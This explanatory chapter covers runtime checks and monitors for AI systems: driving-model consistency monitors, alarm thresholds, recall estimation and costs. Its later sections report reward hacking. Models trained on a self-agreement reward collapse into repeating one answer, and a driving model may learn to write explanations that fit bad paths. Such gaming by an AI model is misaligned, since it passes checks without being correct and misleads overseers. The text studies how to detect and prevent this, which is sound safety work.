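Anyone who runs these checks on a working system has to decide which constraints to write, how much evidence should trigger an alarm, and how to respond to one. The system's developers must also decide whether to train the model to pass the checks. Such training removes violations, but not necessarily the errors that caused them.

### Who writes the checks

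In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues tested how well programmers write software checks. They hired 24 graduate students and gave each the specification of an aerospace program. Working alone, each student first wrote checks from the specification, then added checks to a program that someone else had written from the same specification. The researchers ran the modified programs to see which faults the checks detected.

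Some students wrote much more effective checks than others. Some checks missed faults because students had put the checks in the wrong part of the program. Many others reported errors that did not exist, and adding checks also introduced new faults. Checks based only on the specification were less effective than a mix of those and checks written after reading the code.

However, the checks also found faults that a much larger test had missed. That test compared the results of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues think this is because voting compares only final results, while a check inside a program can examine intermediate ones. AI systems made of several models also have intermediate results, such as the boxes that a detector passes to a route planner.

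The experiment suggests that several people should write checks independently and test them on known errors before anyone relies on them. It also helps to study real outputs first, as Kang and colleagues did before writing their rule against overlapping vehicles.

### A monitor for a driving model

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) measured how several of these choices affect a check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The two are inconsistent if, for example, the explanation describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane.

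The researchers labelled 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand. They rejected 50 explanations as unreliable, mostly because the camera images did not support what the explanation said about the scene. Of the other 100 pairs, 26 were inconsistent.

Their monitor gives the explanation and a list of positions and speeds to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their consistency from 1 (contradictory) to 5. An early version measured sideways movement from the direction the car was initially facing, so following a bend could look like a swerve. In one case the explanation described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved that way. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved left, as described.

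The improved version tests the same constraint but also gives the judge the car's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this cut false alarms from 15 to 4 and raised the number of inconsistent pairs caught from 18 to 21.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can make this monitor stricter or looser by changing which scores trigger an alarm. The table shows the results for the improved version with Opus 5.5, with counts calculated from the study's precision and recall.

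| Scores that trigger an alarm | Inconsistent pairs flagged (of 26) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 74) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 4 | 84% | 81% |
| 1 to 3 | 25 | 17 | 60% | 96% |
| 1 to 4 | 26 | about 50 | 34% | 100% |

Across the four judges tested, the strictest threshold gave 77% to 88% precision and 27% to 42% recall. The loosest gave 30% to 45% precision and 92% to 100% recall.

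The best threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Including scores of 3 catches four more inconsistent pairs but adds 13 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Including scores of 4 catches one more pair and adds about 33 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 33 times as bad. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold if an alarm triggers an emergency manoeuvre and a loose one if it only saves the plan for later review.

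These ratios also depend on how common inconsistency is. The researchers chose their sample for variety, so 26% is not an estimate of how often the model is inconsistent on ordinary roads. If only 1% of pairs were inconsistent, including scores of 3 would make sense only if a miss were more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm. At that rate, the precision of the "1 or 2" threshold would fall from 84% to about 13%.

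### Waiting for a second violation

A car makes a new plan about every tenth of a second, so the monitor can wait to see whether the next plan is also inconsistent. The researchers tested several such rules on 92 pairs, 25 of them inconsistent, using the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge. The counts below are again calculated from precision and recall.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Inconsistent pairs flagged (of 25) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 67) | Precision | Recall |
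|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current plan is flagged | 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Two plans in a row are flagged | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Three plans in a row are flagged | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Two of the last three are flagged | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Three of the last five are flagged | 17 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Requiring two flags in a row removed 14 of the 16 false alarms but made the check miss seven more inconsistent pairs. Requiring three in a row made it miss another four and removed no more false alarms.

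Waiting for a second flag helped because most false alarms did not repeat. If false alarms were independent from one plan to the next, a rate of 16 in 67 would produce about four double alarms, but there were only two. A false alarm with a lasting cause, such as an outdated map, would recur with every plan, so waiting would not remove it.

Some of the lost recall may not matter. The researchers labelled only the last plan in each sequence, so an unflagged earlier plan may have been consistent. A bad plan may also do no harm if the car replaces it a tenth of a second later.

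An operator can't wait for another frame to confirm an alarm about a police report or a predicted molecule, but can require two separate monitors to agree. NASA describes a larger version on the Space Shuttle, where five computers required majority agreement on all test signals. This used a lot of computing power but was very effective at preventing false alarms.

### Deciding what an alarm does

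After a check fires, the system can log the violation and continue, or it can intervene. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, lists four alternatives to letting an action go ahead: changing it, blocking it, switching to a backup, or referring it to a person. Or, who founded the AI company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs a certain distance to stop:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *m*,

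where *v* is its speed, *τ* the delay before it brakes, *a* its deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not continue at that speed. The system could block the movement, but it could also slow the robot to 1 m/s, at which it needs only 0.76 metres.

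The right response to an alarm depends on how much time there is and whether stopping is safe. A person can review a police report before an officer signs it, but not a plan that a car will carry out in a tenth of a second. Braking hard on a motorway can cause a collision, so the car might respond to an alarm there only by leaving more distance to the car in front.

It also depends on how many alarms are raised by real danger. In the driving study, the improved monitor with Opus 5.5 raised 25 alarms, and only seven were for unsafe paths. Braking automatically at every alarm would therefore usually have interrupted safe driving. The monitor also missed two of the nine unsafe paths because those paths matched the explanations given for them.

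The operator needs a record of every response. To help investigators reconstruct what happened, Or recommends saving the inputs, the proposed action, the constraints, the evidence and the decision. NASA recommends using a log of failures to improve a system's built-in tests.

### The full cost

Simple rules take almost no computing time, but language model judges can be too slow for a car. The table shows how long each monitor in the driving study took to check one plan, and its F1 score. All the monitors except the fixed rules used lane data.

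| Judge | Median time per check | Tokens (words or parts of words) generated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no judge | 0.002 s | none | 0.38 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | none | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 691 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 4,757 | 0.71 |

The judges' times do not include preparing the data and the prompt. Opus 5.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.82, but the researchers could not time its individual answers.

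A single DeepSeek judge could check only one plan in 38. Checking every plan would require about 38 judges in parallel and 25 million tokens per hour of driving, and each result would still be almost four seconds late. Qwen3.5-4B would respond about 24 seconds after the planned path had ended. The persistence rules above used this judge, so a car could not apply them in that form. Only Jev and the fixed rules were fast enough. Jev had the lowest F1 score of the improved monitors, and the fixed rules had the lowest of all monitors.

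For systems that don't need immediate results, cost matters more than speed. Suppose a million outputs produce 2,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, as in the earlier Bayes example. If each output costs $0.001 to check and each alarm takes a person three minutes to review, at a cost of $1.50, checking costs $1,000 and review costs $4,485, or about $2.70 per error found. Reviewing outputs at random would cost about $150 per error, because only one in 100 is wrong.

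Extra model calls can quickly raise the cost. If the check needs 20 calls per output at $0.001 each, the cost rises to about $12 per error, mostly for outputs that never raise an alarm. Extracting people, places and times from documents has the same drawback, since a program must process every document to find the few that conflict. An operator can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on important or suspicious outputs, but an error that passes the cheap check will then never reach the expensive one unless the output is important.

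### Measuring what the checks miss

Reviewing a check's alarms measures its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, an engineer can take outputs that people have confirmed as correct, introduce errors by changing a time, a distance or a name, and count how many the check detects. Buerkle and colleagues did this with positions and speeds.

Inserting errors to test a check takes little work and can be repeated after every software update, but the measured recall depends on which errors the engineer inserts. Someone who has written a check for officers in two distant cities will naturally insert that kind of error and find a high recall. Real errors from past incidents are a better choice, although they include only those that someone noticed.

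A random sample of outputs that passed gives an estimate for actual use. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and a check flags 1,000, of which 800 are wrong. People then examine 500 of the 99,000 passes and find five errors, or 1%. This suggests that the check missed about 990 errors, so its recall is

800 / (800 + 990) = 45%.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true error rate among the passes could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts recall between about 26% and 71%. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and the operator could conclude only that recall was probably above 57%. To show that recall was above 90%, the operator would have to review about 3,300 passes and find no errors.

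The people who label this sample should not know which outputs passed, because they may look less carefully if they expect everything to be right. They also need better information than the check used. For example, a labeler who reads a police report without watching the recording will miss many of the same errors the check missed.

A second check can give a rough estimate of recall without labelled passes. The stereo check by Ramanagopal and colleagues found 1,509 missed cars, and their temporal check also found 493 of these, or 33%. If the two checks found errors independently, the temporal check's recall would be about 33%, and since it found 1,335 missed cars, the total would be about 4,090. But the checks probably find the same easy cases more often than chance would predict, which would make the true recall lower than 33%. The estimate also leaves out missed cars that neither check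 could detect.

Developers with labelled data can directly measure a check's recall, the share of wrong outputs it flags. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) describes a monitor that compares an image classifier's output with its internal activity. On labelled test images, the monitor flagged 60.56% of wrong outputs and 2.04% of right ones. Its recall could change in deployment if the images differed from the test images.

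### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also train a model to pass a check. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where the check was whether a model's repeated answers to a problem agreed. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise, so the training needed no answer key.

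At first this worked well. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. In each case, its peak accuracy was roughly double its accuracy before training. On two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

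But when training on DAPO continued past about 400 to 600 steps, accuracy collapsed while the reward suddenly rose. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. These answers agreed with each other, so they earned the reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

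Suppose the answer a model gives most often is right on 60 of 100 questions, and on those questions the model gives it 70% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. A single answer is then right 50% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. Before training, asking again would usually have produced a different answer on the 40 questions. After training, the answer never changes, so this check can no longer detect the errors.

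Studies from 2026 found a similar rise and fall in other models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. All of them eventually failed, and when they failed depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in maths remained stable with the majority reward.

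### Why wrong majorities can still help

The single-question argument explains the collapse but not all of the early gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority reward and tested it on difficult problems outside the training data. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. So training corrected some majority answers instead of only making the model repeat them.

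This can happen because each training step combines many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong majority has little effect by itself. If the wrong majorities on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of problems. The useful part of the update grows in direct proportion to that number, so using four times as many problems halves the relative effect of the errors.

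The researchers tested this by changing some of the rewards for correct answers and comparing the resulting update with the original. They measured how similar the two updates' directions were on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), where 0 means unrelated.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, with random changes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
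| Correct answers, with changes based on response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, with more changes based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The estimates correct for noise, so they can slightly exceed 1. Random changes had almost no effect on the direction, but the same number of changes based on one shared rule largely ruined it. Similarly, averaging sensor readings removes independent noise but not an error that all the sensors share.

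It may also explain why the majority reward works at first and then fails. Wrong majority answers are harmless while they differ from problem to problem, but if the model gives the same answer to every problem, the error is shared and averaging can't remove it. Wilson and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they analysed only the first 20 steps of training.

Even in those 20 steps, rewarding correct answers worked better than rewarding the majority answer. On a set of 500 maths problems, the majority reward raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from rewarding correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for the correct-answer reward. Most of the majority reward's gain in single-answer accuracy therefore came from the model giving the majority answer more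 often.

### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the worst results by stopping training early. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. A small labelled set was enough because accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same time. The reward was still rising at that point, so they could not have used it to decide when to stop.

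They also tried training on fixed majority answers from the original model. This gave similar accuracy and stabilised training, because the model could no longer change the target by changing its own answers. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed answers gave a much weaker training signal in the right direction than up-to-date majorities, even though the fixed answers were nearly as accurate.

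Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems delayed the collapse. Very small training sets also appear safer, since He et al. found that training on them avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. The method therefore suits adapting a model to a particular task better than long training on a large dataset.

Another remedy is to reward agreement across different wordings of a question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this kept training stable where training on the ordinary majority reward collapsed. In one example, a model trained on the ordinary reward reasoned correctly but answered "0" to match the majority. In principle, a model that always answers "0" would also be consistent across wordings, so the remedy makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

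A reward based on something outside the model gives training a target that doesn't move with the model's answers. A fixture list, for example, stays the same however often a model repeats a false claim. He et al. found early signs that training can keep improving a model when checking a solution is easier than producing one. But outside constraints can still leave plausible errors, as they did for Pearl and other models built to produce valid molecules.

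### Which checks to keep out of training

There is a good case for training models on hard constraints, because it never penalises an entirely correct output, it needs no labels, and removing a violation before release is better than leaving users to handle an alarm. Training on soft constraints is riskier. For example, a detector trained never to let a car disappear between frames might learn to report cars that have driven out of view.

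A model can learn to pass a check without becoming more accurate. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 30 of those errors break a physical constraint. After training, every output passes the check, whether the model corrected those 30 errors, leaving 70, or replaced them with 30 that don't break a constraint, leaving 100.

Driving models have this problem too. Alpamayo-R1, from the same family as the model Yu and colleagues tested, was trained with rewards for making its explanations match its actions. A model can earn this reward by correcting its path or by writing an explanation that fits a bad one. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Alpamayo models by Foutter and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

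Developers can detect this by keeping some checks out of training. The held-back checks should test different constraints from the ones used in training, since new examples of the same constraint would mostly show how well the model had learned to satisfy it. For example, developers could train a forecasting model on pairs of opposite questions and hold back the check on conditional probabilities. If the model then violates the first check less often but not the second, it has probably learned the rule for opposite questions more than it has learned about the world. If it violates both less often, that is better evidence of improvement, but only labelled answers can confirm it.

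A held-back check also loses value if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 equally accurate versions whose violation counts average about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The version with the fewest violations will have about 81 by chance alone. Choosing it makes the results look 19% better than average, so developers need a separate set of checks or labels for the final test.

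To protect users, operators can still run a check held back from training on every output and block violations, as long as developers don't use the results to train or select the model. If a violation is dangerous enough that developers decide to train on it anyway, they should write a new check to hold back in place of the old one.
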